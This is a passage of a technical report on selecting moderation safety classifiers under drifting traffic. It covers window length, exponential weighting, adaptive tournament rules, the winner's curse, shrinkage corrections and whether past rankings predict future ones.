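The error changes slowly near the best window length. At the lower drift rate, any window from four to eleven weeks gives an error within 0.2 points of the lowest, so an operator only needs to get the length roughly right.

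Han and colleagues derive the same rule when there is one label per period. The best window length scales with the drift rate $D$ as $D^{-2/3}$, and the error scales as $D^{1/3}$. Earlier work had shown that this scaling of the error is the best possible. If the drift rate falls to an eighth of its value, the best window becomes four times as long and the error halves.

The best window is shorter when there are more labels per week. With only the ten harmful messages in a random weekly sample, the best window at the faster drift rate is about five weeks, and the error bound is 6.6 points instead of 2.8.

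These windows guard against the worst case, in which every week is as out of date as the oldest one. If the gap moves steadily in one direction, the average week is only half as out of date, and the window with the smallest mean squared error is about five weeks at the faster rate and 13 at the slower. If the gap moves half a point up or down at random each week, many of the movements cancel out, and the best window is about 11 weeks. The pattern of the drift can therefore matter as much as its speed.

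The operator usually knows neither. The measured gap changes by about 4.7 points from one week to the next by chance alone, enough to hide a drift of half a point.

### Fading old labels out

An operator can also keep all the old labels and give them less weight as they age. With exponential weighting, each week counts a fixed fraction $\lambda$ as much as the week after it, so labels from $j$ weeks ago have weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^j$. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, measure the information in weighted data by its effective sample size, using the same formula as for unequal sampling weights. For exponential weights over a long history, this comes to

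$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\ \text{weeks}.$$

To match a window of $k$ weeks, $\lambda$ has to be $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.75 for seven weeks. The average age of the labels is then also the same under both methods, three weeks for a seven-week window. Under a steady drift, the two methods therefore have the same bias and the same noise.

They differ after a sudden change. The table shows how much of the total weight still falls on traffic from before it.

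| Weeks since the change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-week window | 71% | 43% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential weights, $\lambda=0.75$ | 56% | 32% | 18% | 10% | 3% |

Exponential weighting responds faster at first than a plain window, but old traffic always keeps some weight. The economist John Muth showed in 1960 that exponential weights give the best forecast of a randomly drifting quantity measured with noise. A plain window is simpler to explain and audit, and it suits a service where changes are rare and abrupt.

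Exponential weighting still requires choosing how quickly to forget, since $\lambda$ plays the same role as $k$. Brock and Nagler mention backtesting as one way to choose the weights. An operator would do this by comparing several values of $\lambda$ in a walk-forward test.

### Setting the window from the data

Han and colleagues propose a rule that chooses the window without knowing the drift. It relies on the fact that a short window is noisy but nearly up to date. If a longer window gives a very different average, by more than chance would explain, the longer one probably contains outdated traffic. To compare two candidates, the operator takes the difference between their losses on each labelled message and follows these steps:

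1. For every window length $k$, compute the average difference $\hat\Delta_k$.
2. Compute a noise term from the number of labels in the window, $n_k$, and the standard deviation of the differences, $\hat v_k$:

$$\hat\psi_k=\hat v_k\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n_k}}+\frac{8M\log(2/\delta)}{3(n_k-1)} .$$

Here $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure, and $M$ is the range of possible differences.

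3. Compare the average with that of every shorter window $i$. Subtract both noise terms from the disagreement, count any negative result as zero, and take the largest value as the bias term:

$$\hat\phi_k=\max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\Delta_k-\hat\Delta_i|-\hat\psi_k-\hat\psi_i\Big)_+ .$$

4. Use the window with the smallest sum $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$, and pick the candidate with the lower loss over that window.

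Candidates A and B from the start of this report illustrate the rule. B's miss rate is 4.8 points higher than A's while 90% of attacks are role-play, but 8 points lower once half of the attacks use encoded text. In this example, the mix changed four weeks ago and the operator has 100 harmful labels a week. The table uses $\delta=0.1$ and $M=0$, and ignores sampling error in the measured leads. It also assumes that, on each kind of attack, the weaker candidate misses everything the stronger one misses.

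| Window | B's measured lead | Noise term | Bias term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.0 | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 2 weeks | 8.0 | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 4 weeks | 8.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 8 weeks | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 16 weeks | −1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The eight-week window has the smallest sum. Half of that window predates the change, so it understates B's lead, but it still favors B. A fixed 16-week window would have kept A. Two weeks earlier, the adaptive rule would also have kept A, because the shorter windows did not yet have enough labels to distinguish the shift from noise.

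With high probability, the error in the gap measured over the chosen window is at most three times the smallest sum of true drift and estimated noise that any window could achieve. The proof considers two cases. If the rule picks a longer window than the ideal one, the bias term already includes a comparison of the two, which limits how far apart their averages can be. If it picks a shorter window, that window contains no more drift than the ideal one, and its noise term cannot be large because the rule picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and noise terms. The loss from picking the wrong candidate is never more than the error in the measured gap, so the same bound applies to it.

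The settings behind that guarantee are very cautious. The difference in misses on a harmful message can be −1, 0 or 1, so $M$ should be 2. A 95% guarantee over a year of weekly data requires $\delta$ to be about 0.0003. With those values, the noise term for a single week in the example is 63 points. An operator who kept a year of history would use all of it and take about 20 weeks to switch to B.

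In their experiments, Han and colleagues set $M$ to zero and $\delta$ to 0.1. This makes the rule much more responsive, but their theorem doesn't cover the version they tested. An operator should treat both settings as adjustable and check them in a walk-forward test.

### Why the rule compares pairs, and how it handles eight candidates

An operator who ran the rule on each candidate's miss rate separately and chose the candidate with the lowest rate would often discard useful labels. Suppose attacks become harder to detect, and the miss rates of R and S rise from 10% and 15% to 20% and 25%. Old labels now understate both miss rates, so the rule would shorten both windows. But the gap is still five points, so the rule could keep the whole history if it were run on the gap instead.

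Brock and Nagler analyse a similar case in regression. They let the amount of random noise in the outcome change over time, which adds the same amount to every model's expected error. The best model therefore stays the same, and using the full history introduces no bias. But a common measure of drift, based on the change in each model's error, keeps growing, and relying on it would lead to discarding old data. Their result concerns training a model, but the same reasoning applies to choosing between finished classifiers.

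For more than two candidates, Han and colleagues use a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, for example, the first round has four pairs, the winners form two pairs, and a final decides between the last two. This takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and each comparison has its own window. If the best candidate loses a comparison, the candidate that beats it is worse by no more than the error in that comparison. These errors can add up over the three rounds, so the final choice can be worse than the best candidate by up to three times the largest error in any one comparison.

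Han and colleagues prove a sharper guarantee for the tournament, but only for regression with squared error and an input distribution that never changes. In moderation, new jailbreaks change that distribution. Han and colleagues' guarantee for comparing two models still applies to moderation because it covers any bounded loss and allows the inputs to change.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, changed the tournament and called their version ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection). Each round, ATOMS picks one candidate at random, called the pivot, and compares it with all the others. Those that beat the pivot go on to the next round, and if none does, the pivot wins. The winner has therefore beaten every earlier pivot. If one of those pivots wrongly eliminated the best candidate, the winner has still beaten that pivot,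 so at most two errors add up, however many candidates there are.

Using a different window for each pair of classifiers can produce inconsistent results. A might beat B over the last four weeks, B beat C over the last twenty, and C beat A over the last ten, so the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. With eight candidates, an operator can easily check for such loops by running all 28 comparisons, since the labels and scores already exist.

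### Tests on topics, house prices and stock returns

Han and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods on two simulated series and two real datasets. The first real task was to estimate the weekly share of machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv that concerned deep learning, over 200 weeks. Only five papers a week were available for choosing between models, much like the shortage of labels an operator faces. The second task was to predict Dubai apartment prices from 211,432 sales over 192 months. The candidates were two kinds of prediction model, each trained on five different lengths of history.

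The table gives errors averaged over 20 runs. The errors for the paper topics are excess risks (the error beyond that of a perfect estimate), in thousandths, and those for the apartments are mean squared errors of the logarithm of the price. The simulated results, which come from Han and colleagues' slides presenting the work, are also excess risks.

| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
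| Simulated, nearly constant | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Simulated, large changes | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Paper topics | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Dubai apartments | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

On the real datasets, the adaptive rule came fairly close to the best fixed window but did not beat it. On the paper topics, its error was about 40% higher than that of the 64-week window. On the apartments, however, a window with the same number of periods (64 months) had an error 28% higher than the adaptive rule's. The rule mainly protects an operator against choosing a very bad window.

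A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive rule on both real datasets, to the precision of the published figures. The adaptive rule clearly outperformed that window only on the simulated series with large changes. An operator who expects moderate drift could therefore start with a medium-length fixed window and adopt the adaptive rule only if it does better in a walk-forward test.

The results for ATOMS are more favourable. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Capponi and colleagues used it each month to choose a model for predicting the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 129 variables. The candidates were random forests and several kinds of linear model, trained on different lengths of history. The table compares the $R^2$ of ATOMS with that of fixed evaluation windows over the period from January 1990 to November 2016. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions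 as accurate as always forecasting a return of zero.

| Period | ATOMS | 32 months | 128 months | All history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2016 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 1990 recession | 0.027 | 0.009 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| 2001 recession | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| 2007–2009 recession | 0.041 | −0.001 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

Over the whole period, ATOMS improved on the best fixed window by 14%, a difference of only 0.006. A different fixed window came closest to ATOMS in each recession, which shows why the length is hard to choose in advance. ATOMS's margin over the best fixed window was large only in 1990, in a test that lasted five months. The data began in 1987, so the 128-month window and the full history were still identical at that point.

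The advantage of ATOMS also depends on how people use the predictions. Capponi and colleagues built investment portfolios from them and calculated the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability. When the size of each prediction determined how much to invest, ATOMS had a ratio of about 0.33, against 0.30 for the best fixed window. When only the direction mattered, the ratios were 0.359 and 0.354. Choosing between two classifiers also depends only on the sign of the difference in their performance, so an operator might see a similarly small benefit.

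In the 2007–2009 recession, the full history did better than the latest 32 months, even though conditions were changing. Capponi and colleagues suggest this happened because data from a crisis are very noisy and older data may include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one. Older data would also help in moderation when attacks disappear and later return.

### Copied attacks, late labels and regular patterns

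The guarantees for both adaptive rules assume independent samples, but copied attacks are not independent. Suppose one spam campaign supplies 40 of this week's 100 harmful messages, and R misses all 40 while S catches them. The measured gap changes from five points in R's favour to 37 points in S's favour. With the settings from the experiments, the adaptive rule would cut its window to two weeks and select S, which is the right choice only if the campaign continues. Calculating the noise term from campaigns instead of single messages would make the rule less likely to treat one campaign as a lasting change.

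In *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, Halkiewicz (2026) studies the same balance when estimating a percentile of recent forecast errors. The more strongly neighbouring errors are related, the less information a window of a given length contains. On six real series and 93 from a forecasting competition, a recent window did better than the full history in 86% of comparisons. The paper is a single-author preprint about forecasting, but the method resembles setting a classifier's threshold, because a 1% false alarm rate corresponds to the 99th percentile of the scores on harmless messages. Harmless messages are plentiful, so the window for setting thresholds can often be shorter than the window for comparing misses.

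Han and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the current period. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the newest labelled traffic is five weeks older than the traffic the classifier will face next week. At a drift of 0.5 points a week, that gap adds 2.5 points of error, which no choice of window can remove. ATOMS is designed for the next, unseen month, and its error bound includes any change between the labelled data and that month. But its bias term compares past windows only with one another, so it cannot measure a change that has not happened yet.

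Averaging over a window also ignores trends. In the earlier example, P's miss rate rose steadily while Q's stayed near 10%. After three months, P was still ahead by one point, and any average of those months would have favoured it. A straight line through the three monthly gaps between their miss rates would have correctly predicted a small lead for Q in month 4.

However, extending a trend is much noisier than averaging. With six weeks of data, a forecast for the following week from a fitted line has 2.3 times the standard error of the plain average. With 100 harmful labels a week, the standard error is about 3.1 points instead of 1.3, so fitting a line makes sense only when the trend is strong.

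Seasonal patterns are another gap, which Han and colleagues leave for future work. If abuse changes in a similar way before every election, labels from the last campaign may be more useful than last month's. Both rules consider only unbroken windows that end with the latest data, so an operator who expects such a pattern has to select the campaign weeks by hand.

### Restarting after a known break

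The operator knows the date of some changes, such as a new moderation policy, a new product feature or a model update, and can restart the window on that date without waiting to detect the change in the data. If the change that put B ahead of A had been of this kind, the operator could have identified B about 98% of the time with one week of new labels, whereas the adaptive rule needed four weeks.

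Restarting discards labels that may still be useful. With a weekly noise of 3.3 points and one new week of labels, leaving out the last week before the break reduces the mean squared error only if the break moved the gap between two candidates by more than about 4.7 points. With four new weeks, the threshold is 3.7 points. A minor clarification of the policy is unlikely to move the gap that far. A major rewrite might, and the operator can then make some of the older data usable again by having reviewers relabel the messages on which the candidates disagree.

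Some safety classifiers use a language model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. A classifier trained on one version's embeddings may fail completely when the model is updated, because the new version's embeddings can be different.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates. They trained simple toxicity classifiers on news comments embedded by two Qwen models, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, which is 50% for random scores. AUC fell from 85–90% to about 50% when they added a modest amount of random noise. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so an operator watching confidence alone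 could easily have missed the failure.

The experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how likely it is. The team did not test real model updates and lists the size of the changes they cause as an unknown. They describe the noise that caused the collapse as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The combined noise has a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, so it rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees.

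The team also reports a collapse when every embedding moved in the same direction. This is surprising because such a shift should add almost the same amount to every score and barely change their order.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update and checking it on fresh labels. The updated version should count as a new candidate for selection, because its predecessor's scores are weak evidence of how it will perform. The operator can still run old labelled prompts through the new model and score them again if the policy and the traffic have not changed. Ten labelled harmful messages would be enough to reveal a total collapse, because a classifier with random scores and a 1% false alarm rate misses 99% of harmful messages. Old chatbot outputs are less useful for this check, since the new model will produce different ones.

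The restart should apply only to comparisons that involve the updated classifier. If S depends on a model that has changed and R does not, R's past comparisons with the other six candidates remain valid. Vendors may update commercial classifiers without announcing it. An operator can detect this by sending the same few hundred stored messages to each candidate every day, because a lasting change in the scores on identical text means the classifier has changed.

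## Why recent winners fall back

The candidate with the lowest measured miss rate in the chosen window, which an operator would naturally pick, will usually do worse in the next window, even if the traffic stays the same. The reason is statistical. Recent experiments on this effect used language model benchmarks and online A/B tests, not safety classifiers.

Suppose all eight candidates in the example service truly miss 10% of harmful messages, and reviewers test each one on its own 100 harmful messages. Each measured miss rate then has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of the eight will, by chance, average about 5.7%. (This assumes normally distributed errors. An exact binomial calculation gives just under 6%.) In the next window the winner gets a new chance error, which averages zero, so its expected score is 10%.

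Statisticians call this decline regression to the mean. Its cause is the winner's curse, a bias that makes the top-scoring candidate look better than it is. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

A rolling window can make regression to the mean look like gradual decay. If the operator chose the winner on a seven-week window, six of those seven lucky weeks are still in the window a week later. The winner's measured miss rate will climb by about 0.6 points a week for seven weeks, even if its true miss rate never changes. An operator could easily mistake this climb for attackers adapting.

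### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias grows with the number of candidates, because more candidates mean more chances for a lucky score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each score and $\kappa_K$ the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's measured miss rate is too low by $\kappa_K\sigma$ on average.

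| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_K$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| Winner's measured miss rate (true rate 10%) | 8.3% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.8% |

Every version that the operator scored counts as a candidate, including those they discarded.

Testing the candidates on the same messages reduces the bias. If the sample happens to contain unusually hard messages, every candidate's miss rate rises, which gives none of them an advantage. The bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between candidates. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the bias is $\kappa_K\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The overlap between the misses of R and S in the earlier example gives a $\rho$ of about 0.5. This reduces the bias for eight candidates from 4.3 points to 3.0, and the winner's measured miss rate is about 7%.

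Hu and Tang (2026) measured this overlap in a related setting in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. Between 40% and 56% of the variance in the measured gains was common to all the versions compared.

Real differences between the candidates also reduce the bias, because a clearly better candidate can win without luck. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the bias is never larger than it would be if all the candidates were equally good.

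*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias on 14 public language model benchmarks. It ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the estimate for the two tied leaders was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. An operator with 100 harmful messages has fewer examples than 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

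### An overstated score and a wrong choice

The winner's curse can leave an operator with false expectations, and noise can make them choose the wrong candidate. These are separate harms. Let $\hat m$ be the winner's measured miss rate, $m$ its true miss rate, and $m^*$ the lowest true miss rate among the candidates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link the two harms with an identity, which for miss rates is

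$$\underbrace{m-\hat m}_{\text{overstatement}}=(m^*-\hat m)+\underbrace{(m-m^*)}_{\text{cost of a wrong choice}} .$$

When all eight candidates have the same true miss rate of 10%, the winner's recent score overstates its performance by an average of 4.3 points. Because the candidates are equally good, the operator loses nothing by picking the lucky one, unless they used its score to plan staffing or promise results.

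The table shows both harms for two candidates whose measured gap has an assumed standard error of 3.3 points, the same as for R and S with 100 harmful messages.

| True gap (points) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement of the winner (points) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Average cost of a wrong choice (points) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The winner's recent score overstates its performance most when the candidates are tied. Wrong choices reduce average performance most when the candidates differ by about 2.5 points, a gap small enough for mistakes to be frequent and large enough for them to matter.

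### How much of a lead to expect next time

Shrinkage corrects for the winner's curse by pulling each measured score towards the group average. The right amount depends on how much of the spread in the scores is real. Suppose that the candidates' true miss rates vary around an average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that chance errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The measured rates then have a variance of $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Their covariance with the true rates is only $\tau^2$, because the chance errors are unrelated to the true rates. The best straight-line prediction has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance, so the expected true rate is

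$$\mu+B(\hat m_i-\mu),\qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points and $\sigma$ is 3, then $B$ is 4/13, or about 31%. A candidate that measured 4 points better than average should turn out about 1.2 points better. On the example service, that means 62 fewer missed messages a day, rather than the 200 expected from a 4-point lead.

If reviewers test all the candidates on the same messages, $\sigma^2$ should include only the error that differs between them. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, $\sigma^2$ falls from 9 to 4.5, $B$ rises to 47%, and a 4-point lead shrinks to 1.9 points.

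The operator doesn't know $\tau$ but can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. With eight candidates, this estimate is very rough. In the example with separate messages, it would be zero or negative about a third of the time, which would wrongly suggest the candidates are all equally good. Averaging the estimate over many past windows makes it steadier.

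In a 1977 article, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Roberto Clemente led with .400, and the group average was .265. Efron and Morris kept 21% of each player's difference from the group average, which gave Clemente a predicted average of .294. He hit .346 over the rest of the season. Thurman Munson, who had started with .178, hit .316. Shrinking the averages this way reduced the total squared error across all 18 players by a factor of about 3.5.

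Shrinkage can undervalue a candidate that is far better than the rest, as Berman and colleagues warn. It underestimated Clemente, who really was an exceptional hitter, by almost as much as his early average had overestimated him.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on the rewritten instructions and checked every version on 600 questions that the model had not used to choose between them. When the model used 16 questions to choose, between 1% and 51% of the best version's measured lead over the average version was real, depending on the task and model. The unadjusted leads were 5.0 points away from the true leads on average. After shrinkage, the averages differed by only 0.6 points, although any single run gave an imprecise estimate of $B$.

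Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all the scores are equally noisy, because every score moves the same fraction of the way towards the same average. It still reduces the expected gain from switching, which matters if switching takes work. A lead of 4 points might justify a difficult migration when a lead of 1.2 would not.

The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a challenger missed one of 25 harmful messages (4%), while an established candidate missed 28 of 400 (7%). The average true miss rate is 10%, and $\tau$ is still 2 points. The challenger's standard error is about 6 points, so its $B$ is 10% and its expected miss rate is 9.4%. The established candidate's standard error is 1.5 points, so its $B$ is 64% and its expected miss rate is 8.1%. The challenger has the lower measured miss rate, but the operator should expect the established candidate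 to miss fewer harmful messages.

### When the winner suited conditions that have ended

A winner can also fall back because its lead was real but temporary. Candidate B from the first example beats candidate A when many attacks use encoded text. If a campaign of encoded attacks lasts for one window, B will win that window and lose the next. Labeling more traffic from the first window would only confirm that B was better during the campaign.

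For next month's choice, temporary differences act like additional noise. Suppose that the candidates' true miss rates within a month have a variance of 4, as before, but that only 1 of this lasts from month to month and the other 3 comes from passing conditions. With a noise variance of 9, the share of a lead that should last is

$$\frac{1}{1+3+9}=\frac{1}{13},$$

so a 4-point lead becomes 0.3. Even with unlimited labels, only a quarter of the lead would last.

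To find out which cause is at work, an operator can split one window's labels at random into two halves and check how well the candidates' scores agree. Both halves come from the same conditions, so only noise can make them disagree. The operator then makes the same comparison between successive windows, where changing conditions can also cause disagreement. The samples must be equally large, so a half from one month belongs with a half from the next. With 100 harmful messages in each half and a separate sample for each candidate, the expected correlations are:

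| Differences between candidates | Two halves of one month | Halves from successive months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Real and lasting | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Real but three-quarters temporary | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Low agreement in both comparisons suggests that the operator needs more labels. If only the halves from the same month agree, the conditions are changing, and the operator should trust last month's ranking less, no matter how many labels it is based on.

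With eight candidates, a correlation from one pair of months has a standard error of nearly 0.4, so the operator needs to average over many months. Two years of monthly comparisons would reduce the standard error to about 0.08 at best.

When attacks are copied, variants of one campaign land in both halves of the split and make the results agree. Keeping each campaign in one half shows whether the lead extends to other attacks from the same month. If the results then no longer agree, the winner probably led because of one or two campaigns.

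### Corrections and what they cost

**A fresh confirmation window** is the simplest correction. The operator chooses a candidate using one set of labels, then scores it on newer labels that were not used to choose it. The new score is free of the winner's curse and reflects any change in conditions since the choice. The operator should also score the incumbent on the same messages to measure the gap between the two.

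The main drawbacks of confirming a winner on fresh labels are delay and noise. Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the latest version on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. The labels also stop being fresh once they have influenced a choice, so an operator who rejects one winner and tries the next on the same confirmation set is now using that set to select.

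**Resampling** estimates the bias without new labels. In Xu and colleagues' proposed method, an operator with 100 harmful messages would draw 63 at random with replacement, keeping all the candidates' verdicts on each message together. The operator would find the winner in the draw and note how much lower its miss rate is there than in the full set. After thousands of draws, the operator would average these differences, multiply the average by $\sqrt{63/100}$, and add the result to the original winner's miss rate.

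The team checked the method by choosing a leader on one random half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half. The average error in the leader's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because resampling can't show how lucky a particular winner was.

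**White's reality check**, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000, tests whether any challenger really beats the incumbent. The operator records the largest measured improvement and resamples the data many times. In each resample, they subtract each challenger's original improvement from its new one, so that none has a real advantage, and record the largest result. If that result is often as large as the original improvement, the evidence for switching is weak.

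Suppose seven challengers are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each measured gap has a standard error of 3 points. A one-sided test of a single challenger at the 5% level requires a lead of 4.9 points, but the best of seven will pass that mark about 20% of the time. The reality check raises the mark to about 7 points, so it misses more real improvements. A challenger that is truly 5 points better would pass the higher mark only about a quarter of the time, compared with half for the lower one. Including clearly bad challengers can also make the test too strict, a problem the economist Peter Hansen addressed with a modified version in 2005.

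**The probability of backtest overfitting** tests the selection method rather than the winner. David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues developed it for investment strategies. The operator cuts the history into an even number of blocks, such as 16. For every possible set of eight blocks, the operator picks the candidate that performs best on that set and checks where it ranks on the other eight. The probability is the share of the 12,870 combinations in which the winner ranks below the median. If all the candidates are equally good, it should be about half.

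An operator who has tried dozens of window lengths and weighting schemes in a walk-forward test can use this method to check whether the best one was just lucky. It takes computation but no extra labels. But many of the combinations use later blocks to choose and earlier ones to check, so the result can't replace a test in time order.

**The zoom correction** gives a margin of error for the winner. It comes from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), and its margin is narrower than that of the usual Bonferroni correction because it concentrates on candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. Bonferroni widens every candidate's interval until all the intervals are likely to contain the true miss rates at once. With eight candidates and a standard error of 3 points, Bonferroni increases the 95% margin from 5.9 points to 8.2, so a winner measured at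 5.7% could have a true miss rate as high as 13.9%.

A simple version of their method starts with the candidate furthest behind the winner. If that candidate trails by more than four times the current margin, the method sets it aside, recalculates the margin for the remaining candidates, and repeats. This gives the limit that guards against an overstated score. The other limit uses twice the margin. When every other candidate is far behind, the result approaches the ordinary interval.

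The method also works when candidates share errors in unknown ways, as they do when reviewers score them on the same messages. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, it cut the number of models that might have the highest true win rate from nine to six.

The example operator would gain little from the zoom correction. Four times the 8.2-point margin is about 33 points, and eight decent classifiers are unlikely to differ by that much, so all eight would stay in the calculation and the margin would remain 8.2 points. The correction is more useful with hundreds of candidates, many of them clearly bad, or with far more labels.

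### When correcting the score improves the decision

A more accurate score doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments, including some modelled on an A/B testing platform where 82% of the changes had no effect. When the options were nearly tied, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates. It involves choosing an option on each half of the data, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the two results. Shrinkage often had the smallest typical error. But the uncorrected averages over all the data did best at identifying the top option.

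Splitting the labels therefore makes a wrong choice more likely if the operator chooses on only half of them. With R and S, using 50 harmful messages instead of 100 raises the chance of picking S from 6% to 14%. The average number of extra messages missed because of wrong choices rises from 16 a day to 35. The operator can avoid this by choosing on all the current labels and confirming with next week's, which takes a week longer.

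Hu and Tang tested whether stricter rules for accepting a change improve a long series of decisions. In their main study, whose design they fixed in advance, they compared three such rules with keeping any version that scored better. The first rule used shrinkage, with settings from a pilot study, and accepted a version only if its expected gain was positive. The second required a version chosen on half of the questions to be confirmed on the other half. The third required a significant McNemar test.

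None of the other rules reliably beat the simple one. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points lower on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. On a task of sorting questions by type, the significance test finished 7.4 points lower with one model and 12.3 points lower with another, because it rejected too many real improvements. The simple rule's scores exceeded its accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

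Reusing the same questions may explain part of this result. Once a lucky version becomes the incumbent, every challenger tested on those questions has to beat its inflated score. The simple rule may therefore be stricter than it looks, and an extra safeguard may reject too many challengers. Hu and Tang found that versions accepted against an earlier winner overstated their gains less than the pair's model of fresh questions predicted. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. An operator with overlapping windows could see the same effect, because the incumbent's lucky weeks stay in the comparison.

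These experiments tested instructions for language models, and most changes proposed after the first made things worse. An operator choosing among eight established classifiers has a different mix of candidates. The results still give good reason to correct any score that the operator reports or weighs against the drawbacks of switching, and to try a stricter switching rule in a walk-forward test before adopting it.

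### When splitting the data leaves the bias in place

Scoring the winner on unused data removes the winner's curse only if the new scores are unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how this check can fail when a predictive model supplies the outcomes. Of the 55 management studies they examined that used data to improve decisions, 53 relied on a model to estimate what would have happened under the new decisions. Even if researchers use one model to choose and another, trained on separate data, to check, both models can make the same systematic mistakes.

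A simulation of assigning refugees to cities demonstrated the problem. It was built so that no assignment method could raise employment above its level under random assignment, but the standard evaluation still showed gains of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee assignment had reported gains of between 22% and 75% with similar methods. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were false, but it shows that this kind of evaluation can show gains of that size when none exist.

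Something similar happens in moderation when a language model judge labels the messages. Suppose all eight candidates miss 10% of harmful messages, and the judge wrongly labels 5% of harmful messages as harmless. One candidate's misses include all of that 5%. By the judge's labels, it misses only 5.3% of harmful messages, while a candidate whose errors are unrelated to the judge's still misses 10%. The candidate that shares the judge's errors will lead in both halves of a random split and again next week, although it has no real advantage.

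Bastani and colleagues note that the usual corrections remain valid when someone chooses from a fixed set of options and measures real outcomes for each. To meet these conditions, an operator would need to score the finalists against human labels. If a model supplies most of the labels, the operator can use a random sample of human labels to measure and remove the model's bias, as in prediction-powered inference.

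## Whether past rankings predict future rankings

An operator who installs last month's best classifier assumes that the ranking will last. Luck and temporary conditions make that less likely. Most of the evidence on how long rankings last comes from language model benchmarks and economic forecasting. A brief search found no study that ranks safety classifiers in successive periods, but two papers contain the scores needed to calculate such rankings.

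### Nineteen models on twelve dated datasets

Thomas and colleagues tested whether past rankings of language models predict future ones. They assembled 12 datasets of dated items, each covering 7 to 21 years. The items included patents to classify, software vulnerabilities to rate and questions about news articles. They compared 13 open models from four families and ran six of them both with and without written-out reasoning, which made 19 candidates in all.

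For each year or month, each forecasting method used only the earlier scores to predict every model's next score. The simplest methods used the average of all earlier scores or the latest score. The most elaborate was Chronos-2, a model pretrained to continue series of numbers. The monthly test used ten of the datasets because the other two lacked usable monthly dates. The table gives the average size of the forecast error in percentage points.

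| Forecast | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
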